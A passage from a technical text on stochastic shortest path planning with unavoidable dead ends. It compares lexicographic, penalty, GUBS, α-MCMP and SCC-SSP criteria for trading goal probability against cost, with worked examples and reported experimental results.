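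The effect of the extra objective also depends on where it ranks. If it comes before cost, as progress does in Lacerda and colleagues' planner, a robot that can no longer complete its task will take any amount of time for a slightly better chance of checking one more office. If it comes after cost, it only decides between plans that tie on both probability and cost. Under MCMP it would still guide the robot after a failure, because MCMP assigns no cost to anything the robot does from then on. In their 2019 paper, Lacerda and colleagues also let the designer rank progress above the probability of completing the task, but they warn that the resulting plan may often come close to finishing with no chance of doing so.

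## How much cost a tiny gain in probability can justify

The lexicographic criterion ranks goal probability above cost, just as Lacerda and colleagues' planner ranks progress above cost. So under this criterion, any increase in goal probability justifies any finite cost. That cost is finite in each problem, but no single upper bound holds across all problems.

### A cost without limit

Choose any gain in probability ε between 0 and 1, and any finite cost M. There is always a problem in which the criterion selects a plan that costs M more than the alternative and raises the goal probability by only ε. The proof needs a start state, a goal, a dead end and two actions:

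- "Safe" costs M + 1 and always leads to the goal.
- "Cheap" costs 1. It leads to the goal with probability 1 − ε and to the dead end with probability ε.

The safe action ranks first whatever it costs, because 1 is greater than 1 − ε. Each plan ends after one action, which costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, so success-only cost equals all-runs cost and the result holds for S3P, iSSPUDE and MCMP. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, use this construction to prove that the extra cost can be arbitrarily large while the gain is arbitrarily small.

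The proof works even without a high-cost action. Suppose the safe action costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 1/(M + 1) and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. Repeating it reaches the goal with probability 1, at an expected cost of M + 1. So for any M, a problem with three states in which every action costs 1 can have a safest plan with an expected cost above M.

Freire and Delgado illustrate the problem with a person who has to cross a river above a waterfall. She can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge, at a cost of 10,000, or enter the water sooner and swim. Each stroke takes her one step across with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries her one step downstream. Suppose the crossing takes three successful strokes, each stroke costs 1, each step downstream is one metre, and she walks 20 metres upstream from the waterfall before swimming. She goes over the edge only if the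 current carries her downstream 20 times before her third successful stroke, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a trillion. Walking and swimming together cost about 24, but the criterion still selects the bridge.

### The implied price

Let one plan have goal probability p1 and all-runs cost V1, and let a safer plan have p2 and V2. The implied price of choosing the safer plan is

(V2 − V1) / (p2 − p1)

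This ratio is also the dead-end penalty D at which the two plans tie. With a penalty for failure, their expected costs are equal when

V1 + (1 − p1) D = V2 + (1 − p2) D

Collecting the terms in D gives (p2 − p1) D = V2 − V1. The D that solves this equation is the implied penalty for failure, and anyone who prefers the safer plan acts as if the penalty is at least this large.

In a small example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. The second action's extra cost per unit of added probability is 2/0.5 = 4. If the dead-end penalty D is 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3. If D is smaller, the planner chooses the first action.

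Suppose a factory can give a job to a robot, which completes it with probability 0.90 and costs $100, or to a human worker, who completes it with probability 0.95 and costs $500. The factory pays these amounts even when the attempt fails. Over 1,000 jobs, the human costs $400,000 more and avoids 50 failures on average, which is $8,000 per failure avoided. If a failed job loses the factory $3,000, the expected cost per job is $400 with the robot and $650 with the human, but the lexicographic criterion still selects the human because the human is more likely to complete the job.

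The price is slightly lower if the factory pays only for completed jobs. The expected payment is then 0.90 × $100 = $90 for the robot and 0.95 × $500 = $475 for the human, so the price is $385/0.05 = $7,700. Whenever failed runs cost nothing, a plan's expected cost is its success-only cost multiplied by its goal probability, and the price is calculated from the difference between these expected costs. Freire and Delgado compare a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9 at a success-only cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The implied price is 89,911 if failures are free and 99,900 if failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

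When there are more than two plans, the relevant comparison is between the safest plan and the next-safest one worth considering. Suppose the factory can also have a second worker inspect the job, which raises the goal probability to 0.951 and the cost to $2,500.

| Plan | Goal probability | Cost | Implied price of the step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the job undone | 0 | $0 | – |
| Robot | 0.90 | $100 | $111 |
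| Human | 0.95 | $500 | $8,000 |
| Human and inspector | 0.951 | $2,500 | $2,000,000 |

The inspected job has an implied price of about $47,000 when compared directly with the robot. That average is far below the price of the last step, in which the factory spends $2,000 to gain a tenth of a percentage point, a rate of $2 million per unit of probability. Under the safest-then-cheapest criterion, the factory takes every step in the table. A planner with a fixed penalty stops at the last step whose price is below the penalty.

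For the traveller with the concert ticket, the implied price of taking the business jet is about 41,000, for a concert worth 300.

### Whether a large penalty reproduces iSSPUDE

Kolobov and colleagues' Theorem 7 equates iSSPUDE with a large enough dead-end penalty. The theorem covers both goal probability and cost, and the part about probability is sound. Every less safe policy has a finite implied price relative to the max-prob policy with the lowest all-runs cost. There are only finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, so one of these prices is the highest, and any penalty above it rules out all the less safe policies.

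The part about cost fails in the yard problem. The penalty adds 2D/3 to the cost of both the ramp and the window, so the ramp's total cost is 2/3 lower than the window's however large D is. iSSPUDE nevertheless selects the window.

By this calculation, a large penalty reproduces MCMP's choice. This result rests on the arithmetic alone, not on a published correction to the theorem, but it agrees with a narrower result in Freire and Delgado's paper. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, a safer plan ranks above a less safe one, and a lower-cost plan ranks above a higher-cost one when both reach the goal with probability 1. They don't claim that the cost ranking holds for plans that reach the goal with equal probability below 1. Theorem 7 does hold whenever S3P and MCMP have the same optimal policies, as they do when pmax is 1.

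A different kind of penalty would reproduce iSSPUDE's choice in the yard. If a failed run cost exactly D in total, with any earlier spending refunded, a policy's expected cost would be

pmax × Ksucc(π) + (1 − pmax) × D

for every max-prob policy, and the cheapest would be the one with the lowest success-only cost. The drawback is that the planner then has to keep track of how much each run has spent, because the refund depends on it.

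### No single penalty is large enough

The threshold is finite in each problem, but it has no upper bound across problems. For any fixed D, we can choose M and ε so that M/ε is greater than D, and the penalty method then picks the cheap action. Freire and Delgado also prove this, and show that no discount factor works for every problem either.

For the yard, the threshold is 70. In general, a modeller who knew pmax and the next-highest goal probability, pnext, could be sure of a penalty above

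V(MCMP) / (pmax − pnext)

provided no cost is negative. The gap in the denominator is rarely known in advance and can be minute. If two plans differ only after twenty independent mishaps, each with a probability of 0.1, the gap is at most 10⁻²⁰.

Choosing an enormous failure penalty to be safe can hide the costs altogether. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10²⁰ leaves the stored number unchanged. Plans that fail equally often would then appear to tie even if one cost far more.

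### What the ranking accepts

#### Continuing when there is almost no hope

Suppose a survey drone is caught in a tree. It can either shut down, which ends the mission, or try once to free itself, at a cost of 50 and with a one-in-a-million chance of completing its survey. Under S3P and MCMP, the drone makes the attempt because any chance of success ranks above none. Compared with shutting down, this amounts to accepting a cost of 50 million per expected completed survey.

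If a failed attempt leaves the drone where it was and able to try again, it keeps trying until it succeeds, which takes a million attempts and costs 50 million on average. P* in the tree is 1 because repeated attempts eventually succeed, so a controller that calls for help when P* reaches 0 would never call.

Kolobov and colleagues build a stopping rule into their finite-penalty model. If the expected cost of continuing, including the risk of the penalty, is D or more, the agent pays D and gives up. For a plan with goal probability p and all-runs cost V, continuing is worthwhile only if

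V + (1 − p) D < D, or V/p < D

They added this rule because under a simpler version, which charged D only at dead ends, a small chance of reaching the goal could have a higher expected cost than certain failure. For example, suppose D = 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is then 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the dead end's 100. With the rule, the agent gives up in that state at a cost of 100. In the concert example, giving up means staying at home. The lexicographic criterion has no such rule.

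Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, gives the more familiar example of a passenger who has to catch a flight. Maximizing the probability of getting there may well mean leaving absurdly early, perhaps as soon as the planning is done. The passenger would also take a taxi at any fare over a much cheaper bus if the taxi were infinitesimally more likely to arrive in time. A strict ranking rules out what Crispino calls an "infinite-infinitesimal" compromise, which accepts a vanishing loss of probability in return for a vast saving.

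#### Harm to other people

A modeller may record damage to other people as part of an action's cost. In an ordinary SSP, this discourages the action in proportion to the damage. Under the lexicographic criterion, the damage affects only the choice between plans with exactly equal goal probabilities.

Suppose a barge has to reach port by morning and has a 0.980 probability of doing so. Opening a sluice would raise the water level and increase that probability to 0.981, but it would also flood fields downstream and cost the farmers 200,000. The barge operator's safest-then-cheapest planner opens the sluice, which implies a price of 200 million per additional expected arrival. It would make the same decision if the damage were a thousand times greater.

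If flooding counts as a failure, the ranking reverses, because opening the sluice has a goal probability of 0. The planner will accept any private cost to make flooding slightly less likely, which may or may not be what the operator wants. The modeller has to decide in advance which harms belong to the first objective, because counting a harm only as a cost gives almost no protection against it when a more harmful plan is even slightly more likely to succeed.

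#### Rare but enormous costs

When plans tie on goal probability, the criterion compares only their average costs. Suppose two plans both reach the goal with certainty. One always costs 100, and the other costs nothing in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 99,000 in the remaining one. The second plan ranks higher because its average cost is 99.

This weakness comes from the classical SSP. In *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, Meggendorfer (2022) objects that a policy chosen by expected value accepts arbitrary risks for a minimal improvement in the average. This matters most for tasks carried out only once, such as planning a rover's path on Mars, because bad luck can't even out over repeated runs. Meggendorfer proposes minimizing conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction t of runs. With t = 1%, the steady plan has a CVaR of 100. The other plan costs 99,000 in 0.1%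 of runs and nothing in the rest, so its worst 1% of runs have an average cost of 9,900.

Meggendorfer's algorithms assume that a proper policy exists. In a problem with unavoidable dead ends, one could apply them to the reweighted problem from S3P's second stage, which has such a policy and preserves the relative probabilities of successful runs. This would give a max-prob policy whose successful runs have the lowest CVaR of cost among all max-prob policies. The method would still select a policy with a higher goal probability, however high its average or worst-case cost.

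#### Costs that rarely count

Exact ties usually come from the structure of a problem. For example, two plans may perform the same risky actions in a different order, or use two identical doors. Plans that take different risks seldom have exactly the same goal probability, so in a problem made up of such plans, goal probability decides nearly every choice and cost is rarely considered.

A tiny change in a probability estimate can also abruptly change which plan is selected. Suppose two plans have a goal probability of 0.95, one with an expected cost of 1,000 and the other with an expected cost of 1. The cheaper plan is selected. If a revised estimate raises the more expensive plan's probability to 0.9500001, that plan is selected instead, and the expected cost rises from 1 to 1,000, even though the difference in probability may be too small to measure.

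### The conflict with expected utility

In expected utility theory, if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, then there is a function U that assigns a number to every outcome so that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected U is higher. The section *Constructing a utility function* in LaValle's planning textbook states this result and concludes that it is then safe to choose actions by maximizing expected utility.

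One of the axioms is continuity. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that, for some probability α below 1, a gamble that gives A with probability α and C otherwise is still better than B. So C cannot be so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes the gamble no better than B.

Let A be reaching the goal at a cost of 1, B reaching it at a cost of 10, and C failing to reach it. The lexicographic criterion ranks A above B and B above C. A gamble that gives A with probability α and C otherwise reaches the goal with probability α, while B always reaches it. The criterion therefore prefers B to the gamble for every α below 1, even 0.999999999, so no such α satisfies the axiom.

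It follows that no utility function can represent the ranking. If one existed, it would have to satisfy

α U(A) + (1 − α) U(C) < U(B)

for every α below 1. As α approaches 1, the left-hand side approaches U(A), so U(A) could not be greater than U(B). But A ranks above B, which requires U(A) to be greater.

The criterion satisfies the other standard axioms. It compares every pair of plans, its rankings are transitive, and mixing two plans with the same third plan in equal proportions does not reverse their order. Only continuity is in dispute. Supporters of continuity can point out that people drive across town to save a few dollars, even though driving slightly raises their risk of death. Opponents can answer that people ignore such risks without weighing them, and that careful planners should not do the same.

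### Freire and Delgado's alternative

Freire and Delgado object that the lexicographic ordering allows no smooth trade-off between cost and the probability of reaching the goal. They argue that a planner should accept a small increase in the risk of failure if this lowers the cost enough. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) repeat the objection in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, naming iSSPUDE, S3P and MCMP.

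Their alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run the utility

u(C) + Kg if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it fails

where C is the run's total cost, u falls as cost rises but stays between two limits, and Kg is a bonus for reaching the goal. If Kg exceeds the distance between the limits, every successful run is better than every failed run, whatever they cost. This resembles the lexicographic criterion, but it applies to single runs. Plans are ranked by expected utility, so a plan with a lower goal probability can still win.

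Kg also limits how much probability a saving can buy. Let the limits of u be 0 and 1. A plan with goal probability p′ can beat a safer plan with probability p only if

p′/p > Kg / (1 + Kg)

With Kg = 1, a plan can be preferred to one that always succeeds only if it succeeds more than half the time. With Kg = 89, the ratio of the new plan's probability of success to the old plan's must exceed 89/90, so no saving can justify moving from 0.90 to 0.89 or lower, but a large enough saving can justify a smaller loss. Crispino compares GUBS with the lexicographic, penalty and discounted criteria and finds that only GUBS both permits infinite-infinitesimal compromises and lets the user set such a limit without knowing the problem.

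Freire and Delgado ran experiments on a river 5 cells wide and 100 long, with a bridge that guaranteed success at a cost of 201. A lexicographic planner always takes the bridge. With Kg = 1, the GUBS policies reached the goal with probability above 0.96 at all three strengths of current. In the settings they tried, the bridge was the best plan only in the strongest current.

Under GUBS, the policy must depend on the cost accumulated so far, because the same additional cost lowers u less when the accumulated cost is already high. Freire and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the case where u falls exponentially with cost. They also prove that, once the accumulated cost passes a certain level, the best policy maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties.

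An agent using exponential GUBS can therefore become as persistent as a lexicographic one. Suppose u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and Kg = 1. Once a run has accumulated a cost of 100, further costs can lower its utility by at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, in total. Any action that raises the goal probability by more than that is worth taking, whatever its cost. The agent weighs cost sensibly at the start of the task but effectively ignores it later, when a person might consider giving up. A fixed penalty does not have this effect, because each additional unit of cost counts the same however much the run has already accumulated.

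### What can be said for the strict ranking

The theorem on unbounded cost proves that problems exist where the ranking selects a policy with a very large extra cost for a tiny gain in goal probability, but not that such problems are common. Kolobov and colleagues' experiments contain some evidence that they may not be. A dead-end penalty of 500 was enough to select the same policy as the ranking on all 21 of their test problems. This could happen only if, compared with any less safe policy, the selected policy added at most 5 units of cost per percentage point of goal probability gained.

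With this ranking, the modeller also doesn't have to guess a penalty. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, although they find that inspecting a problem usually suggests a workable value. If D is even slightly too low, the planner can choose a much riskier plan. Suppose one plan always succeeds at a cost of 10 and another succeeds with probability 0.01 at a cost of 0.09. With D = 10, their expected costs are 10 and 0.09 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.99, so the planner selects the plan that fails 99% of the time. With D = 10.02, it selects the plan that always succeeds.

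If failure really costs 10, this choice is harmless because the two plans are almost equally good. If failure really costs 100 and the modeller guessed 10, the chosen plan has an expected cost of 99.09, compared with 10 for the other plan. The strict ranking cannot make this mistake, but it can accept too much cost for a small gain in the probability of success. Which error is worse depends on whether the modeller is more likely to regret a failure or a high cost.

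Teichteil-Königsbuch gives a different reason for separating goal probability from the cost of successful runs. He thinks the only proper way to optimize them is to treat them as two criteria, because in a single total, the costs of failed runs can lead the planner to choose a policy that steers away from the goal. This is a good argument against discounting and badly chosen penalties, but it doesn't show that one criterion should have absolute priority, since a planner can compute both separately and still trade one for the other.

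The most direct defence of always putting safety first is that no amount of money can make up for some failures, as with the Everest climbers who consider their lives priceless. Yet few climbing parties would spend 10 million on equipment that lowered the risk of death by one in a billion. A party that refuses values avoiding a death at less than 10¹⁶, which is enormous but finite.

For a planner in that position, the ranking can still be a good approximation if the problem limits the extra cost it can justify per unit of goal probability. Suppose costs are nonnegative, no plan costs more than 50, and any two different goal probabilities are at least 0.001 apart. The limit is then 50 / 0.001 = 50,000. Anyone who values avoiding failure at more than that would make the same decision with a penalty as with MCMP, and doesn't need to work out the exact figure.

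## Limiting the price with probability slack or a cost budget

Under the strict ranking, the person above the waterfall walks 10,000 metres to the bridge to avoid a risk of about 1.6 in a trillion. If she required only a goal probability of at least 0.999999, she could swim instead, at a cost of about 24. A modeller can limit the cost of added safety by setting a minimum goal probability like this one, or by setting a cost budget and finding the plan with the highest goal probability within it.

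### A floor on goal probability

A floor replaces the first objective with a requirement,

P(π) ≥ pmin

and the planner minimizes cost among the policies that meet it. A firm might require, for example, that 95% of its deliveries arrive. If pmax is only 0.83, no policy can meet that requirement, so it helps to compute pmax first and set the floor relative to it. The floor can be pmax − δ, where δ is the slack, or α × pmax, where α is a number between 0 and 1. These are the same floor when δ = (1 − α) × pmax. With no slack, the lexicographic criterion returns.

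The factory in the earlier example can leave a job undone, give it to a robot, give it to a human, or have a second worker inspect the human's work. If it may divide its jobs among these options at random, the cheapest ways to meet four floors are as follows.

| Slack | Cheapest plan | Goal probability | Expected cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human and inspector | 0.951 | $2,500 |
| 0.001 | Human | 0.950 | $500 |
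| 0.01 | Human for 82% of jobs, robot for 18% | 0.941 | $428 |
| 0.051 | Robot | 0.900 | $100 |

A slack of 0.001 saves $2,000 per job because it lets the planner drop the inspector, whose implied price was $2 million. Raising the slack to 0.01 saves only another $72.

A floor limits how much goal probability the planner gives up, but it doesn't limit the cost of reaching the floor. Suppose the inspector raised the goal probability to 0.971 and each inspected job cost $2 million. With a slack of 0.01, the floor would be 0.961, and the factory would have to inspect about 52% of its jobs, at an average cost of over $1 million per job. Slack keeps the factory from paying for gains no larger than the slack, but larger gains can still cost any amount.

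Some earlier models also use a floor. Roche and colleagues discuss AtLeastProb, the problem of deciding only whether some policy meets a given threshold. A planner can stop at the first such policy it finds, even if that policy is wasteful. They also discuss the chance-constrained SSP, which limits the probability of entering undesirable states and minimizes the average cost of all runs over a fixed number of steps.

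### α-strong priority

Crispino introduced a property called α-strong priority to describe how much goal probability a criterion can give up. A criterion has this property if, in every SSP, it ranks policy π at least as high as policy π′ only when

P(π) / P(π′) ≥ α

for every π′ with a positive goal probability. With α = 0.95, the criterion never prefers a policy whose goal probability is less than 95% of the alternative's, however much money it would save.

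The lexicographic criteria satisfy this condition at α = 1. They rank π at least as high as π′ only if π is at least as likely to reach the goal, so the ratio cannot be below 1. A criterion that satisfies the condition at α = 1 also satisfies it at every smaller α.

A fixed dead-end penalty and discounting both guarantee only α = 0, which is no guarantee. With a penalty D of 100, for example, the planner gives up if the only plan that reaches the goal is certain to succeed but costs 101, so the ratio is 0. GUBS can guarantee any α below 1 through its goal bonus Kg. When the utility of cost lies between 0 and 1, a bonus of at least α/(1 − α) is enough, or 19 for α = 0.95.

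Because α is a ratio of success probabilities, it can permit a large increase in failures. If the safest policy fails once in 10,000 runs, α = 0.95 allows another policy to fail about 501 times in 10,000. For a very reliable system, the modeller may prefer to set a limit on the failure probability and calculate α from it.

### Mixing two actions with α-MCMP

Crispino, Freire and Delgado proposed α-MCMP in 2023 as a version of MCMP with this guarantee. It minimizes all-runs cost among policies whose goal probability is exactly α × pmax. It changes MCMP's second linear program only by requiring a flow of α × pmax into the goals instead of pmax. No policy's goal probability exceeds pmax, so the optimal policy's goal probability is at least α times that of any other policy.

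Suppose action a always reaches the goal at a cost of 2, and action b costs 1 and reaches it with probability 0.95, otherwise leading to a dead end. Here pmax is 1. For a target of 0.98, the planner takes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4:

goal probability = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98

expected cost = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The target holds on average over the random choice. A run in which the planner chooses b has only a 0.95 chance of success. This may be acceptable to a company sending thousands of parcels, but less so to someone sending one. If the planner had to choose the same action for every run, only a would meet a floor of 0.98, at a cost of 2. Ruling out random choices also makes larger problems harder to compute, because the planner needs a binary variable for each action, which an ordinary linear program doesn't allow.

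### Why the plan may quit on purpose

Now let a cost 101 and b cost 100, with the same goal probabilities as before and a target of 0.95. Taking b every time meets the target exactly, at a cost of 100. But α-MCMP takes a in 95% of runs and quits immediately in the other 5%, at an expected cost of

0.95 × 101 = 95.95

Both plans succeed equally often, but one fails when b goes wrong, and the other fails because the planner abandons 5% of its runs before they start.

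In MCMP's linear program, only the requirement to reach the goal with probability pmax prevents flow from vanishing at states that are not dead ends. With a lower target, some of the flow no longer has to reach the goal, and the option that costs least may be to let it vanish, which means the policy stops acting.

Cost per success determines whether quitting is worthwhile. If a policy has goal probability p and all-runs cost V, following it in some runs and quitting in the rest lowers both in the same proportion, so V/p stays the same. Action a costs 101 per success and b costs 100/0.95, or about 105, so using a and sometimes quitting is cheaper than using b. In the earlier example, a cost 2 per success and b cost about 1.05. Taking a with probability 0.98 and quitting otherwise would have cost 1.96, more than the mixture's 1.6.

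It makes no difference whether α-MCMP requires the probability of reaching the goal to be exactly α × pmax or at least that much. Any policy above the target could lower its expected cost by quitting slightly more often, so the minimum-cost policy never exceeds the target.

Quitting is useful when a run is unlikely to reach the goal. The survey drone caught in the tree has a one-in-a-million chance of escape at a cost of 50. Suppose that a flight costs 30 and 1% of drones get caught. The escape attempts add 0.5 to the average cost of a flight but only 0.00000001 to its goal probability. With a slack of that size, α-MCMP leaves the caught drones in the trees. With α = 0.95, doing so leaves nearly all of the slack unused, so the planner also keeps about 5% of the drones on the ground. This saves about 1.5 per planned flight, but the planner does it whether or not the operator thinks the saving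 is worth the lost surveys.

#### Forbidding it

The modeller can forbid quitting by requiring that flow into every state outside the dead ends equal flow out of it, apart from the one unit that enters at the start state. Flow can then vanish only in dead ends. In the example with costs of 101 and 100, the planner now takes b every time, at a cost of 100. This constraint also requires identifying the dead ends in advance, which MCMP does not otherwise need.

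This rule can replace quitting with something worse. If another action wrecks the machine at a cost of 1, the planner can take action a in 95% of runs and wreck the machine in the rest, for an expected cost of 96, which is still below 100. To prevent this, the modeller would have to add a penalty of more than 80 for the wreck.

#### Charging for it

A penalty for quitting changes the plan only if it is large enough and does not apply equally to every failure. In the same example, without the wrecking action, quitting in 5% of runs has an expected cost 4.05 lower than taking b. A penalty of more than 4.05/0.05 = 81 per abandoned run gives b the lower expected cost, provided failures under b incur none.

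If quitting and dead ends both incur the same charge D, it adds equally to the expected cost of plans that fail equally often, so quitting keeps its advantage. The charge has an effect only when the target is a minimum probability of reaching the goal, which the planner may exceed. In that case, once D is above 101, abandoning a run costs more than completing it with action a, so the planner always takes a and reaches the goal with probability 1.

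Whether a model should let the agent quit without penalty depends on what quitting means in the application. A factory may be free to decline some orders, but a hospital robot that abandons one delivery in twenty is failing people who expected their medicine, so its model should penalize quitting or forbid it.

### How α-MCMP compares with eGUBS

eGUBS is the version of GUBS in which the utility of a run's cost C is e^(λC), with λ below 0. With λ = −0.1 and a goal bonus of 20, it always takes a in the example with costs of 101 and 100. The expected utility is about 20 for a and 19 for b. At these costs, the exponential is so close to 0 that a saving of 1 hardly counts.

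The α-MCMP paper compares the two criteria on one problem from each of three domains. Navigation is a grid where the agent can disappear, with less risk along longer routes. River is the crossing above a waterfall, and Triangle Tireworld is the road network where a car can get a flat tire. The problems have 101, 200 and 19,562 states. For each of seven values of α between 0.00001 and 0.999, the paper sets the goal bonus just high enough to guarantee α-strong priority, then varies λ.

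α-MCMP always reached the goal with probability α × pmax, as its definition requires. The eGUBS policies always did better than that, often by a wide margin. In River with λ = −0.5, eGUBS reached the goal with probability 1 when α was only 0.001, but with probability of about 0.07 when α was 0.00001. In Navigation, most values of λ gave a goal probability either close to 0 or close to the maximum, while λ = −0.1 also produced a policy at about 0.47.

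For eGUBS, α is therefore only a loose lower limit on the goal probability. α-MCMP gives the user the requested probability, even when a much safer plan would have almost the same cost. The experiment compared goal probabilities but not costs, so it cannot show which criterion gave the better trade-off between probability and cost. One practical advantage of α-MCMP is that its policy depends only on the current state, while an eGUBS policy also depends on the cost accumulated so far.

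### Choosing a goal bonus that guarantees a floor

With GUBS, the modeller has to turn a desired floor into a value of Kg. The general bound α/(1 − α) works for every problem, which makes it larger than most problems need. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, derive a value that uses information about the problem at hand. When the lowest possible utility of cost is 0, it is

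K = (pmin × uE − pmax × uL) / (pmax − pmin)

Here uL is the average utility of cost in successful runs of the lexicographic policy, and uE is the highest such average of any policy. Any bonus above K guarantees that the best GUBS policy reaches the goal with probability at least pmin.

A policy below the floor has an expected utility of less than pmin × (uE + Kg), while the lexicographic policy has an expected utility of pmax × (uL + Kg). The two expressions are equal when Kg is K. When Kg is above K, the lexicographic policy has the higher expected utility, so no policy below the floor can be the best one. Finding uE exactly would require solving another planning problem, but the utility of the cheapest path to the goal can replace it because no successful run costs less than that path.

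Suppose the safest plan always succeeds at a cost of 20, the cheapest path costs 10, and the utility of cost is e^(−0.1C). For a floor of 0.9, the formula gives

K = (0.9 × 0.368 − 0.135) / 0.1 = 1.96

whereas the general bound is 9. With a bonus of 2, the planner would accept a plan that succeeds with probability 0.92 at a cost of 10, because its expected utility is 2.18, compared with 2.14 for the safest plan. It would reject a plan with probability 0.91 and a successful-run cost of 15, whose expected utility is only 2.02. That plan meets the floor and costs less when it succeeds, so a planner that minimized success-only cost above the floor would prefer it to the safest plan. The formula guarantees the floor but not the lowest cost.

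Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026), in *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, present this approach as a tractable approximation to that minimization. They tested it on Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocksworld against i-dual, which served as the lexicographic method, and a chance-constrained planner that could give up at no cost. They report a significantly lower expected cost than i-dual's, without the bias toward failure that free quitting creates. Some saving over i-dual is expected, because i-dual had to maximize goal probability while the new method only had to reach the floor.

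### Minimizing success-only cost above a floor

The other 2026 paper solves the problem exactly, under some restrictions. Roche and colleagues define the safety-constrained conditional-cost SSP (SCC-SSP) as

minimize Ksucc(π) subject to P(π) ≥ pmin

If pmin equals pmax, this is S3P. When pmin is lower, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far, unlike in S3P.

The proof uses a problem with two actions. A careful attempt costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and if it fails, the agent can try again. A bold attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Suppose the overall success probability must be at least 0.64. Making one careful attempt and then, if it fails, a bold one succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 and has a success-only cost of about 5.8. A policy that ignores past spending must choose the careful action with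 the same probability at every attempt. To reach 0.64, that probability must be about 0.53, which gives a success-only cost of about 6.1.

#### How the algorithm works

The algorithm requires every cost to be a positive whole number and sets a budget B for each run. A run that exceeds B counts as a failure. The planner adds the amount spent so far to the description of each state, so the problem has no loops and the planner can work backward from the highest spending levels. It then proceeds as follows:

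1. Guess a value λ for the lowest success-only cost.
2. Give each successful run a score equal to its cost minus λ and each failed run a score of 0.
3. Subtract a bonus μ from the score of every successful run, and find the policy with the lowest average score. Adjust μ until the policies found lie just above and just below the floor.
4. Mix these two policies so that the floor holds exactly, and use the success-only cost of the mixture as the new λ.
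5. Repeat until λ stops changing.

The final plan needs at most two policies. The agent picks one at random before the run and follows it throughout. If a single policy meets the floor exactly at the best cost, the agent doesn't need to choose at random.

#### Savings compared with S3P

Roche and colleagues tested SCC-SSP on nine Triangle Tireworld problems and seven River problems, each with at least 1,000 states. They used 20 evenly spaced floors and measured how far success-only cost fell below S3P's. For comparison, they also minimized all-runs cost under the same floors with four dead-end penalties and kept the result with the lowest success-only cost. The table gives the reductions for six problems.

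| Problem | S3P cost | All-runs method, average reduction | SCC-SSP, average reduction | SCC-SSP, largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat tire probability 0.2 | 63.2 | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, probability 0.3 | 72.4 | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, probability 0.5 | 91.0 | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, probability 0.3, extra spares | 47.1 | 7% | 17% | 40% |
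| River, 35 × 35, current 0.2 | 101.0 | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| River, 35 × 35, current 0.4 | 101.0 | 0% | 23% | 45% |

SCC-SSP solved every problem in under 5 seconds, while the all-runs method took up to 51 seconds. SCC-SSP's lower success-only costs are less surprising because, as Roche and colleagues acknowledge, the other methods were not minimizing that cost at a reduced goal probability. The average reductions also weight low and high probability floors equally, so they overstate the reduction for an operator who insists on a high goal probability.

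In the Tireworld problem with extra spares, a penalty can keep the probability of reaching the goal well above the floor. With a penalty of 100, the all-runs method reached the goal with probability 1 at every floor. With a penalty of 50, it reached the goal with probability of about 0.94 even when the floor was only 0.15. SCC-SSP's probability stayed close to the floor throughout, and its success-only cost fell steadily as the floor was lowered.

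At a goal-probability floor of 0.02, SCC-SSP had a success-only cost of 28.4, compared with 39.8 for an all-runs policy with the same goal probability. S3P reaches the goal every time on this problem, at a cost of 47.1, so SCC-SSP's lower cost on successful runs comes with 98 failures in every 100 runs.

#### Failing the expensive runs

When the floor on success probability leaves some slack, the planner can lower the success-only cost by abandoning runs whose cost has become high, although it gains nothing from keeping the cost of failed runs low. Suppose every run can succeed, 90% of them at a cost of 10 and the rest at a cost of 100. The success-only cost is 19 if all of them continue. With a floor of 0.9, the planner can lower it to 10 by making the high-cost runs fail, if it has a way to do so. In the algorithm, a run whose total cost would exceed λ + μ gets a better score by failing.

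A fleet of drones could likewise improve its average arrival time by ditching every drone that met a headwind. S3P cannot do this, because abandoning a run that could still succeed would lower the goal probability below pmax. An operator who uses SCC-SSP should therefore set the floor close to the success rate they want, rather than the lowest rate they would tolerate.

### A budget for expected cost

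Instead of a floor, the modeller can set a budget B and solve

maximize P(π) subject to Kall(π) ≤ B

This is again a linear program over occupation measures. If a max-prob policy costs less than B, many others may also fit within the budget, including wasteful ones. The planner should then minimize cost among them, as MCMP does.

With a budget of $428 per job, the factory gets the same plan as with a slack of 0.01, which has a goal probability of 0.941. With $300, it gives half of the jobs to the robot and half to the human, for a goal probability of 0.925. With $50, it gives half of the jobs to the robot and leaves the others undone. A budget can therefore lead to deliberate quitting too, but here the factory quits because the money has run out, and a higher budget would buy more completed jobs.

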